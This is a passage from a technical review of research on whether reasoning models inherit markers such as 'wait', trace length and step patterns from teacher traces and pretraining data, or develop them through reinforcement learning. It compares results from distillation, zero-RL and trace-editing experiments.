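The gap makes sense because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B under the prompt used for Open-Reasoner-Zero. A training step with 512 attempts, as in DeepSeek's runs, produces about that much text if each attempt is around 800 tokens. Many steps would therefore contain no "wait", and when one did appear, it would be reinforced only if the attempt succeeded. By contrast, a million tokens of R1-style traces contain thousands of "wait"s.

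### The same contrast beyond one word

The voice includes more than the word "wait", and Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a wider vocabulary in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, again using Qwen2.5-32B. They had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then trained the base model on all the responses, including the wrong ones. They compared this student with three zero-RL models from the same base, including Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, on the 2024 AIME.

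Hu and colleagues sorted words into what they call anthropomorphic tokens (such as "okay", "hmm", "wait" and "maybe"), logical connectors (such as "but" and "alternatively") and mathematical reasoning tokens (such as "define" and "simplify"). The student used the first two groups far more than the zero-RL models did, but all the models used mathematical words about equally often. On one problem, DAPO-Qwen-32B starts with "To approach this math problem step by step", while the student starts with "Okay, so I need to find".

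The student's word frequencies resemble those of its teacher, R1, while those of the zero-RL models resemble their base model's. Reinforcement learning changed how often the models used some mathematical words that the base model already used, but it had little effect on words the base model hardly used, such as "alternatively". This matches the pattern for "wait" and covers more words, but it is based on only 30 problems.

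The student also scored higher, at 61.2% against 50.6% for the best zero-RL model. This doesn't show that the borrowed vocabulary helped, because the student may also have learned R1's methods from its traces.

### The stage at which the word arrives

Comparing finished models shows which kinds of training go with frequent use of "wait", but not when a model picks up the word. To find out when, Kou and colleagues used OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. After ordinary pretraining, it writes "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces, the rate is 4.03, and nearly nine in ten uses open a sentence, as they do in R1's traces. By the end of the last stage, still before any reinforcement learning, the rate is 4.94.

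The jump is large, but the traces may not account for all of it. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining solves 0.1% of the problems, compared with 35.7% after mid-training. A model that can barely attempt a solution has few occasions to question one, so some of the increase could come from improved mathematical ability. Mid-training also added other kinds of data along with the traces. Kou and colleagues can therefore identify the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not the documents it came from. A second mid-training run without the traces would be a much stronger test.

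In a small blind audit, annotators judged 2 of 27 uses of "wait" from the pretraining checkpoints to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. The model had already seen "wait" as an ordinary verb, and in mid-training it mostly learned to use the word to stop and reconsider. Even after mid-training, annotators did not judge the other 12 uses to be reflective.

### Two exceptions

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only exception among the zero-RL runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Most of these uses are real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". Other sampling settings gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37, so the increase isn't an artifact of the sampling settings.

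Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. Alibaba has said that one stage of Qwen3's pretraining used a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, but it isn't clear whether that included reasoning traces. The other Qwen3 runs fit this explanation. The same recipe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter base with their own recipe, the rate rose to 0.08 before falling to 0.03. All the Qwen2.5 and Mistral runs in the count ended at or near zero. The Qwen3 bases seem to have been closer to using the word, as one would expect if they had seen some traces. Reinforcement learning may still have built up the habit from almost nothing in this one case, but even so, that model's rate is less than a tenth of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's.

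The exception on the other side is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the one model that trained on traces and didn't take up "wait". It opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues give rates "per 1k" of 98.3 for "but", 28.1 for "perhaps" and 0.2 for "wait", but don't say whether they mean 1,000 tokens or 1,000 sentences. Sentences are much more plausible, because a rate per 1,000 tokens would mean that the model starts a sentence with "but" about every ten tokens. Assuming sentences of about 20 tokens, the rate for "wait" is then roughly 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, so the model almost never uses the word.

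This student learned from R1-0528, a later version of R1. If that teacher also favours "but" and "perhaps", the exception supports the idea that students copy whatever markers are in their data, which is how Kou and colleagues interpret it. Counting R1-0528's sentence openers would test this directly. A search for "wait" alone would miss a student that hedges constantly in other words, so "wait" should not be treated as the whole voice.

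### What later reinforcement learning does to the word

Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning can change how often it does so. The table gives the rates Kou and colleagues measured before and after this training.

| Model before reinforcement learning | How it got "wait" | Rate per 1,000 tokens before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | Mid-training | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base | Pretraining that included reasoning data | 4.95 | 6.62 |
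| MiMo-7B after fine-tuning | The same, then fine-tuning | 3.77 | 6.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning on traces | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, "transplant" run | 512 traces added by Kou and colleagues | 7.52 | 0 |

Both zero-RL runs whose base models already used "wait", OLMo-3 and MiMo, increased its frequency. In OLMo-3, the rate peaked at 17.0 before training ended, and the later uses were often less meaningful. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times, in traces of broadly similar length. The base model used it in questions like "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates something already right.

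The form of the word also changed. The share of OLMo-3's "wait"s in the standard form "Wait," fell from 88.9% at the start to 37.5% at the end, and chains like "Wait, wait" became more common. Heavily used words in human languages change in similar ways. Kou and colleagues found useful things to measure in the history of English, but most of the predictions they drew from theories of grammaticalization failed. For instance, the word's position in the sentence was already fixed before reinforcement learning began and hardly changed.

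Kou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect on how often the word appears when it follows fine-tuning. That holds for the two OLMo-3 Think models, but the MiMo and Phi-4 rows show clear increases.

How often a model writes "wait" also depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting from a reference version of itself. After 400 steps, the model used "wait" 0.81 times as often as at the start, compared with 1.58 times under the released recipe. The two recipes differ in several ways, and a run with a small penalty gave an unclear result, so the penalty may not be the cause of the difference.

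In the most extreme case, the word "Wait" disappeared during reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not use the word, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would amplify it, but after 400 steps it did not appear in a sample of three million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

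Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens to test whether response length explained the word's decline. In the first experiment, almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the 3,072-token limit and received no reward, so training favored shorter responses, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. With the higher limit, the word still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01 per 1,000 tokens in finished responses.

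In another version, the planted sentences opened with "Next,". Reinforcement learning removed most of those too, but about 12% remained. The recipe therefore seems to reduce planted openers in general, and to reduce "Wait," more than "Next,".

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the tool view. If "wait" were useful in itself, training that favours successful attempts should have kept it. A defender of the view could argue that, because the seed traces were short and correct, the model may have learned to write the planted "Wait," without learning to recheck anything. Reinforcement learning would then not have favoured the word. The tool view can more easily explain the increases in OLMo-3 and MiMo, but these don't establish usefulness either. GRPO rewards whole attempts, so a word that merely tends to accompany successful reasoning can also become more common.

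### Larger models and Ring-Zero

The evidence from *Inherited, Not Invented* is mostly observational. Apart from the few that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, the models differ in their data, prompts and training methods as well as in whether they were trained on traces. Each released model also comes from a single training run. The tests were all in English and nearly all in mathematics, and 14 of the 18 zero-RL runs in the count started from Qwen2.5 models.

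The study also counts a word, and a model can reconsider a step without using that word. The count is therefore good evidence of where models get the voice, but much weaker evidence of where they get the habit of checking. Kou and colleagues tried to measure revisions directly, but found that their automatic judge was unreliable. On 60 sentences from OLMo-3, its labels implied that revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% of sentences during reinforcement learning, while human annotators found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

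The other major limit is size. The zero-RL result covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion, and a larger model might develop more habits on its own. The best counter-evidence of this kind comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage, the model solved 84.2% of the problems on the 2026 AIME. The paper reports that the model spontaneously developed several habits, including self-verification and what it calls anthropomorphic traces.

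The traces are informal. One includes "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here" partway through a problem on derived categories, an advanced topic in algebra. Others include "wing it" or "Genius Idea". Scale also seems to have made a difference. Tang and colleagues needed a specially designed reward to encourage self-verification and structured formatting in a 104-billion-parameter model, but the larger model did both without such a reward.

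But Tang and colleagues don't report how often the base model wrote "wait" before training, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning introduced the word or made it more frequent, as in OLMo-3. They present the informal phrases as selected cases and give no rates for them. They also mention filling mid-training with difficult "agent data" and trajectories, which could include text that resembles reasoning traces.

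Their method could also favour rare words more than standard GRPO does. Standard GRPO ignores a token in an update once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio, and a rare word reaches that limit after a tiny absolute increase. A rise from 0.01% to 0.012% for "Wait", for example, is already a 20% change. Tang and colleagues cap the weight of such tokens but keep all of them in the update, specifically to amplify unlikely reasoning tokens, which could let a nearly absent "Wait" become more common. Strengthening the signal for unlikely tokens isn't sufficient by itself, though, since they say DAPO also does this, and the DAPO model in Kou and colleagues' count still hardly ever writes the word.

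Tang and colleagues largely agree with the critics of the aha moment about where the wording comes from. They suspect that the frustration and banter are "corpus-induced artifacts" from internet forums and other informal human writing in the pretraining data. They also write that zero-RL can't produce concepts or techniques that are missing from pretraining. A reward for correct answers can only make a phrase like "brain fart" more likely after the model has learned it from people.

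*Ring-Zero* is therefore evidence against the idea that small amounts of the voice in a base model stay small, more than against the idea that the voice comes from data. The persona view also remains possible. A forum poster who complains, cuts corners and boasts is a recognisable type, and training might have selected that character as a whole. Testing this would require checking whether the three habits tend to appear in the same traces, which a few selected examples can't show.

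R1-Zero is probably like OLMo-3, in that reinforcement learning multiplied its use of a word it inherited from its base model. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already used "wait", and DeepSeek acknowledges the traces in the pretraining data. Kou and colleagues didn't measure that base model, so the size of the increase isn't yet known.

### Inheriting the voice without a named teacher

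The distinction between base models and students of a reasoning model is becoming less useful. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose developers included reasoning data in pretraining, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. Both rates are higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's, although neither model has gone through a separate distillation stage. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested also use the word, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96 per 1,000 tokens.

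Among finished responses, post-training then lowered the rate in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, from 2.21 to 0.90 and from 1.39 to 0.72, and raised it in the two larger ones, from 1.18 to 1.68 and from 0.97 to 1.43.

A base model can pick up the style of reasoning traces even if its developer didn't deliberately choose them as training data. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in web pages it had crawled. Since R1's release, people have posted large numbers of full reasoning traces online, and new crawls will probably pick up many of them. A base model could then learn to write out its reasoning from a mixture of R1, Qwen and human forum posts rather than from a single teacher.

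A claim that a student sounds like its teacher is hard to assess without knowing how the base model wrote before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B hardly used the word "wait" before DeepSeek trained it on R1's traces, so nearly every "wait" in the resulting model could be attributed to the training data. MiMo's rate of "wait" fell from 4.95 to 3.77 after fine-tuning on traces, but someone who looked only at the finished model would see the word often and wrongly assume that fine-tuning had introduced it.

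## How closely the student follows the teacher rather than its own earlier style

Distilling R1 into a base model like Qwen2.5-32B doesn't test what happens to a student's existing habits, because the base model had hardly any reasoning style to begin with. A stricter test is to train a student that already has a strong reasoning style on traces that lack that style.

### A student that stopped going back

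Researchers at Stanford ran such a test in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. The task was to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from the molecules that go into it. The student, Qwen3-8B, was already a reasoning model, and its responses averaged 3,934 tokens. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote a trace for each of 40,000 reactions, and the student trained on every trace three times.

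The researchers then counted backtracking phrases, including reversals like "wait", words for revising like "instead", and words for branching like "alternatively".

| Text | Traces with any backtracking phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| After more training on its own correct traces | 13.6% | 0.32 |
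| After training to prefer its correct traces to its wrong ones | 14.6% | 0.33 |

One way to express the change is as the share of the gap that the student closed. If b is the rate before training, t the rate in the teacher's traces and s the student's rate afterwards, this share is

(b − s) / (b − t) = (11.9 − 0.27) / (11.9 − 0.23) ≈ 0.997

The student therefore moved 99.7% of the way from its earlier rate to the rate in its training data. The share of traces with any backtracking moved about 98% of the way, but that measure partly reflects length, since a short trace has fewer chances to include a phrase on the list. The trained student's traces average only about 490 tokens.

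The student almost never went back, even though the prompt at test time told it to revise its reasoning and try a different mechanism if the product seemed implausible. The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence. Those stages didn't use Kimi K3's traces, so the student could have returned to its old habit, but by then it was learning from its own text, which was already in the new style.

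The student may have kept some of its old habit. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its use of reconsidering phrases rose to 4.9 per 1,000 tokens, about 18 times the default rate. But the list of phrases includes "correction" and "this is wrong", which are natural in a reply to such a message, so the student may just have been echoing it. In reconsidering, the student gave up 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its wrong ones.

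The main caveat is that Kimi K3 was given the correct product when it wrote the explanations the student copied. Its prompt also requested 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings, from the reaction type to a note on how a chemist would plan the synthesis backwards. There is little reason to write "wait" when the answer is known, and the headings leave little room for it. The researchers didn't separate these two causes. They also discarded Kimi K3's hidden reasoning and placed only its finished explanation between the student's thinking tags. So the student followed the training data very closely, but the data don't represent how Kimi K3 reasons aloud when it doesn't have the answer.

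The student learned to write like someone explaining a known result, and it kept writing that way on test reactions whose results it wasn't given. In a way, this makes the copying look more mechanical.

Skill didn't transfer in the same proportion as style. The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, while its teacher, Kimi K3, scored 57.4% without seeing the products. Training on the same traces raised the accuracy of a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the teacher's. Before training, fewer than half of that student's responses reached an answer within 16,384 tokens, but afterwards it needed a few hundred. The researchers didn't count backtracking in the larger model, and they trained each model only once.

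### One student, two teachers

Phrase counts can't show whether a student that copies its teacher's words also copies the order in which it does things. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning steps in traces in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected correct traces from R1-0528, the later version of R1, and from gpt-oss-120b for the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. They then trained one copy of each of four base models on each teacher's traces. Because the two copies of a model start out identical and see the same problems, any consistent difference between them must come from the traces.

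A language model sorted the steps of 100 traces from each teacher into four types:

- *Propose*: try a new idea or an alternative path.
- *Deduce*: draw the next conclusion from what is already there.
- *Verify*: pause to check.
- *Backtrack*: reject the current path and return to an earlier point.

Human experts agreed with the labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200 steps. R1-0528 took about 260 steps per trace and gpt-oss-120b about 113. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1-0528's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's, while deductions made up 62.0% and 74.6%, so verifying and backtracking together made up less than 5% of each teacher's steps. By this measure, R1-0528 differs from gpt-oss-120b more in how often it proposes ideas than in how often it checks them.

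The order of the steps matters too. For each pair of types i and j, a *transition matrix* records

Mᵢⱼ = (times j follows i) / (times any step follows i)

The step after a proposal is another proposal with probability 0.53 in R1-0528's traces and 0.34 in gpt-oss-120b's. If the next step depended only on the current one, the average run of proposals would be 1 / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 2.1 steps for R1-0528 and about 1.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

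The students differ in the same direction as their teachers. On the 2024 AIME, the copy of Qwen3-8B trained on R1-0528 had a "12% higher" probability of following one proposal with another than the copy trained on gpt-oss-120b. The students reproduced roughly 60% of the gap between their teachers if this means 12 percentage points, but much less if it means a relative difference of 12%. In one trace, about a parabola and its rotated copy, the R1-0528 student produces four speculations in a row before it works anything out.

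Unlike with the chemistry student, it isn't possible to work out how much of the old style remained, because Li and colleagues don't give the same figures for the base models before training. Their design shows only that the training data made the students' styles differ from one another.

Li and colleagues listed typical examples of the tokens that their trained Qwen3-8B still predicted worst. "Perhaps" comes first on the list for R1-0528, and "Wait" appears only on the list for gpt-oss-120b. This fits the idea that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, another student of R1-0528, prefers "perhaps" to "wait" because it copied its teacher's preferred markers, although the lists don't show how often each word opens a sentence.

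For the words typical of R1-0528 in the same lists, the student's average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53 during training, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 3% to 22%. Even after training, the student usually couldn't predict when a word such as "Perhaps" would come next. Even a perfect copy would have some of this uncertainty, because R1-0528 itself could have written "Another" at many of the same points, so a student can match how often its teacher uses such words without matching each occasion.

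A low training loss is a poor guide to how much a student has learned from its teacher. Students of R1-0528 had a lower loss overall than students of gpt-oss-120b, about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.6, but they did worse on new problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on R1-0528's traces and 62.7% when trained on gpt-oss-120b's. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% and 50.5%, respectively. The loss was lower partly because R1-0528's long traces contain a larger share of routine tokens that are easy to predict.

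Li and colleagues blame the inherited branching for the lower scores, and tested this in two ways. First, they deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. The deletion hurt students of gpt-oss-120b more than students of R1-0528, as expected if R1-0528's traces contain more steps that lead nowhere. Second, they ranked R1-0528's traces by the share of steps with branching words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share raised its average to 59.6%, while training it on the other half lowered the average to 56.2%. Length doesn't explain the gain, because removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the average to 54.5%.

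The filter doesn't isolate the effect of style, though, because it removes problems along with their traces. R1-0528 may well write "Perhaps" most often on problems where it is guessing.

### R1 beside its own students

In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) also compared moves, using R1 and three of the students that DeepSeek released (14, 32 and 70 billion parameters) on 748 mathematics questions at elementary, high school and college level. They had a language model create labels for the types of step, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Calculation", from 1,000 steps sampled from R1's traces, rather than fixing the types in advance. A second model then labelled every step, and the researchers built a transition matrix for each reasoning model.

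QwQ-32B serves as a control. It has the same architecture and size as the 32-billion-parameter student but learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so any resemblance it has to R1 gives an idea of how similar two reasoning models look when neither trained on the other's traces.

Matos and colleagues found that the students can reason in a style similar to R1's under some conditions, but diverge from it significantly on simpler problems. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a small model to follow its teacher more closely on easy problems than on hard ones.

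They count only transitions between different types of step, so a run of five proposals looks the same as a single one. Their matrices would therefore miss the habit that most clearly separated R1-0528 from gpt-oss-120b. They also ran the two smaller students in compressed form, with 4 or 8 bits per weight, which could explain some of the difference from R1.

### The length of a trace

Length is a cruder feature of style than words or reasoning moves, but it is easy to measure and students copy it closely. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents, using the same set of about 9,600 questions with each of three teachers. Unlike the chemistry researchers, they kept each teacher's reasoning word for word, so each student could copy its teacher's natural style.

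The table gives the median trace length and the share of tasks solved on CL-bench, which tests how well a model applies information from a document. Before training, the student's median trace was 3,026 tokens long, and it solved 13.7% of the tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's trace (tokens) | Student's trace (tokens) | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 | 20.9% | 19.8% |
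| Kimi K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 | 7,626 | 23.9% | 22.8% |

All three students ended up within 10% of their teacher's length. The Qwen3.8-2.4T row is the most informative because the other two teachers write about as much as the student already did. With this teacher, the student's length rose from 3,026 tokens to 7,626, closing 95% of the gap to the teacher.

The scores don't follow the same pattern. Kimi K3 was the best of the three teachers, but its student was the worst of the three students by a very small margin. Kimi K3 can solve these tasks in relatively few tokens, and its student also uses relatively few but lacks the ability to solve the tasks with so little reasoning.

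Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who helps to install a doorbell and gruffly refuses personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Kimi K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and addressed the missing screw, but missed that the question was also personal. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through Mervin's rules one at a time and noticed the personal element. Both teachers had passed. This is only one example, and the three teachers' traces differ in much more than length.

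The trace length a student inherits can change with further training. Wu and colleagues trained a student on Qwen3.8-2.4T's traces and then applied reinforcement learning. Its median trace grew to 10,481 tokens, much longer than any teacher trace it had been trained on.

### Which problems get the long traces

Two models can have the same median trace length and still write their longer traces for different problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first idiom in the title describes someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how he used to walk. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher, as a blue dye is bluer than the indigo plant it comes from.

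Earlier research had found that reasoning models write longer traces on problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues asked whether distilled students keep this pattern. They compared 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students of R1, and six chat models from the same families as the students. The problems covered arithmetic, formal logic, comparisons between items and everyday judgments about causes. For each model they computed

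r = corr(log C, log RT)

where C is the number of tokens the model wrote on a problem and RT is the time people took over it. R1 scored 0.64, the chat models averaged 0.53 and the students averaged 0.34. The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but what they wrote was less closely tied to how hard people found the problem.

The researchers also standardised the models' lengths within each task, so that only the relative effort on each problem counted, and correlated them with R1's. The correlation averaged 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the chat models. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign that training on R1's traces brought the students closer to R1 in this respect.

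Hu and colleagues explain the result with a "linear inflation law". They divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy, plotted the students against the chat models, and fitted a line through the origin with a slope of 2.44. They conclude that a student multiplies its old output length by about 2.44, however difficult the problem is.

This can't be the explanation, at least in its strict form. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much on every problem, then

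corr(log 2.44C, log RT) = corr(log C + log 2.44, log RT) = corr(log C, log RT)

because adding a constant never changes a correlation. The students would have scored 0.53, the same as the chat models, and not 0.34. They must have redistributed their effort among problems as well as increasing it. The slope rests on only six pairs of averages, so it can't reveal what happens from one problem to the next.

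The fall from 0.53 to 0.34 also calls for some caution. The result isn't necessarily wrong, but it probably exaggerates how much the students lost. Hu and colleagues describe the chat models as the students before distillation, but they chose chat-tuned versions over raw base models, and at least DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from the raw base. They also counted only the trace for the students but the whole response for the chat models. Finally, an intermediate version of R1 wrote most of the students' training data, so even a student that copied it perfectly would differ somewhat from the released R1.

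A student's correlation of 0.32 with R1 would be easier to interpret if we knew how strongly two sampled runs of R1 on the same problems correlate with each other. The student would look like a fair copy if that correlation were only 0.5, but a poor one if it were 0.9.

These tasks were mostly easy for the models (the students solved 90% of them on average), and Matos and colleagues also saw the students diverge on simpler problems. One possible reason is that R1 finds the answer to an easy problem early, as in the juggler puzzle, and any further reasoning is optional. The problem then does little to constrain how many times the model rechecks the result. A student could learn how much R1 rechecks on average but recheck on different problems. Nobody has tested this directly.

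### Tracing each sentence to its source

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare the teacher with the student before distillation, one sentence at a time. They split the distilled student's responses to new problems into sentences, then run the finished text through the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. Each model only computes the probability it would have assigned to every token in the text, which is much faster than generating text.

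A sentence's score under a model is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p = exp( (1/n) Σₖ log pₖ )

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A two-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Averaging in this way means that long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

The three scores then determine the label through a set of rules applied in order. The rules use a threshold α of 0.1 and a threshold β between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers choose β for each model and test so that the classes overlap as little as possible. The table uses invented scores to show how the rules work when β is 0.15.

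| Label | Rule | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three scores are within α of each other | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Teacher | The teacher's score is higher than the untrained student's by more than β | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Student | The untrained student's score is higher than the teacher's by more than β | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Boosted | Everything else | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

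Liu and colleagues applied this to two students of R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters and to LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 800 traces from several teachers. They tested the models on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On average, Teacher and Boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output, and Student and Shared sentences made up the rest.

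The share of text that is distinctively in the teacher's style could be a good deal smaller than 70%, because that figure also includes Boosted sentences. The teacher and the untrained student assigned these sentences about the same probability, and distillation raised it further. Liu and colleagues treat them as patterns that were already latent in the student. They report only the combined share, without separate averages.

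The Teacher label does seem to reflect the influence of the particular teacher. Liu and colleagues took a student they had trained on R1's traces and repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-120b in place of R1. Teacher sentences became the rarest class, and Student sentences became relatively common. A generic difference between large and small models wouldn't have produced that change.

Teacher sentences are most common near the beginning of a trace, where the model restates the problem and plans its approach. This fits the impression that a student sounds like R1 from its first words. In the 7-billion-parameter student, teacher sentences also predominate after about 4,000 tokens, but this is probably an artifact. The student's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about that much text, and beyond that point it presumably gives low probabilities to almost any sentence. The rule then attributes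 sentences to the teacher whether or not they sound like R1.

In the two students of R1, Teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Liu and colleagues used this finding to choose training data, picking the response with the most Teacher sentences for each problem. With R1 as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base as the student, this method gave an average accuracy of 58.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 56.2% when responses were picked at random. But picking the longest response gave 57.9%, so most of the gain may have come from longer traces, which tend to contain more sentences of every kind.

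Liu and colleagues separated sentences that carry out the work from sentences that check it or change direction. Nearly all the Shared sentences carried out the work. Some Student sentences checked it or changed direction, and a larger share of the Boosted sentences did. So the students could already question a step before distillation, and distillation made them do it more often. Since "wait" was new to many base models, a student of R1 may well express an old habit in new words. Someone counting markers would mistake that habit for one copied from the teacher.

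## Whether the voice is what makes the student reason better

A model distilled from R1 acquires R1's voice and improves at mathematics in the same training run, so researchers can't tell from the finished model whether one caused the other. They have tried to separate the two by changing the traces before training. Two studies from 2025 did this in opposite ways, and their results appear to conflict.

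### Traces written to a template

Lippmann and Yang tested whether an ordinary chat model could imitate R1's traces well enough to replace them. They gave GPT-4o a prompt based on what they had found in R1's traces, with four stages (framing the problem, exploring, verifying and pulling the results together) and a list of phrases for moving between them, such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". They also told it to backtrack as much as possible. GPT-4o had up to five tries at each question, and they kept only traces that reached the right answer. These 18,242 traces averaged 2,101 tokens and 89 pivots, close to the averages of 2,521 tokens and 93 pivots in a set from R1.

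They trained three chat models on each set and added two controls. One control used questions and answers without traces. The other used the template traces with each final answer replaced by a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems each model solved.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | Template, wrong answers | Template | R1's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
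| Ministral 8B | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 89.0 |

For the Llama model, the template traces produced most of the gain that R1's traces did:

(64.2 − 36.4) / (68.4 − 36.4) ≈ 0.87

The template gave Ministral 95% of R1's gain and Qwen 54%, but the other benchmarks don't show this pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the template gave Qwen 82% of R1's gain, and on GPQA-Diamond the share was between 56% and 60% for all three students. The results therefore don't consistently support the idea that a stronger student has more to learn from R1 itself.

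These shares may make the template look slightly more effective than it is. R1 had solved 25,802 of the original questions, but Lippmann and Yang cut its set down to match GPT-4o's. The comparison therefore left out R1's traces for many of the questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve, and those questions may have been the most instructive.

After training on GPT-4o's traces, the Qwen model solved 46.7% of the AIME problems, up from 16.7%. GPT-4o itself solved only 16.7%, even with the template prompt, so the student didn't simply absorb its teacher's skill.

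Students still improved in the wrong-answer control, but Lippmann and Yang changed only the final answers. They acknowledge that the traces still contain correct reasoning up to that point, and say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. The control therefore shows that students can learn something from sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Even this change removed more than half of the two smaller students' gain, perhaps partly because those students had learned to end good solutions with an answer that didn't follow.

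The answers-only control has a different problem because it removes the voice, the working and the length at once. A more useful control would have been GPT-4o's working, written at the same length in plain textbook prose.

### Traces with the markers removed

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues damaged real reasoning traces in specific ways. They used 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview to train the student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Training on the intact traces raised the student's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%.

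To remove the voice, the researchers listed twelve phrases, including "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm", "But" and "Let me verify". GPT-4o-mini found the sentences that contained them, and the researchers removed every instance. Their description doesn't make clear whether they cut the phrases or the whole sentences. The student trained on the edited traces averaged 63.0%.

Li and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, although 3.3 points is about a third of the 9.6 points that training added. But the loss may be mostly noise. Removing half of the markers gave 65.9% and removing only a fifth gave 62.3%, which would be strange if markers had a steady effect. One of the benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points.

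Errors in the content of the traces also did little harm. A student trained entirely on QwQ's failed attempts averaged 63.1%. This is a harder test than Lippmann and Yang's wrong-answer control, because a failed attempt usually has a mistake in the working. The student still scored 62.0% when 70% of the digits were replaced with random ones, although replacing all of them reduced the score to 2.7%.

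Changing the order of the steps was much more damaging. Li and colleagues had a language model divide each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked something or otherwise changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other traces. The table includes the length of the students' responses on OlympiadBench, one of the benchmarks, and the number of markers in them.

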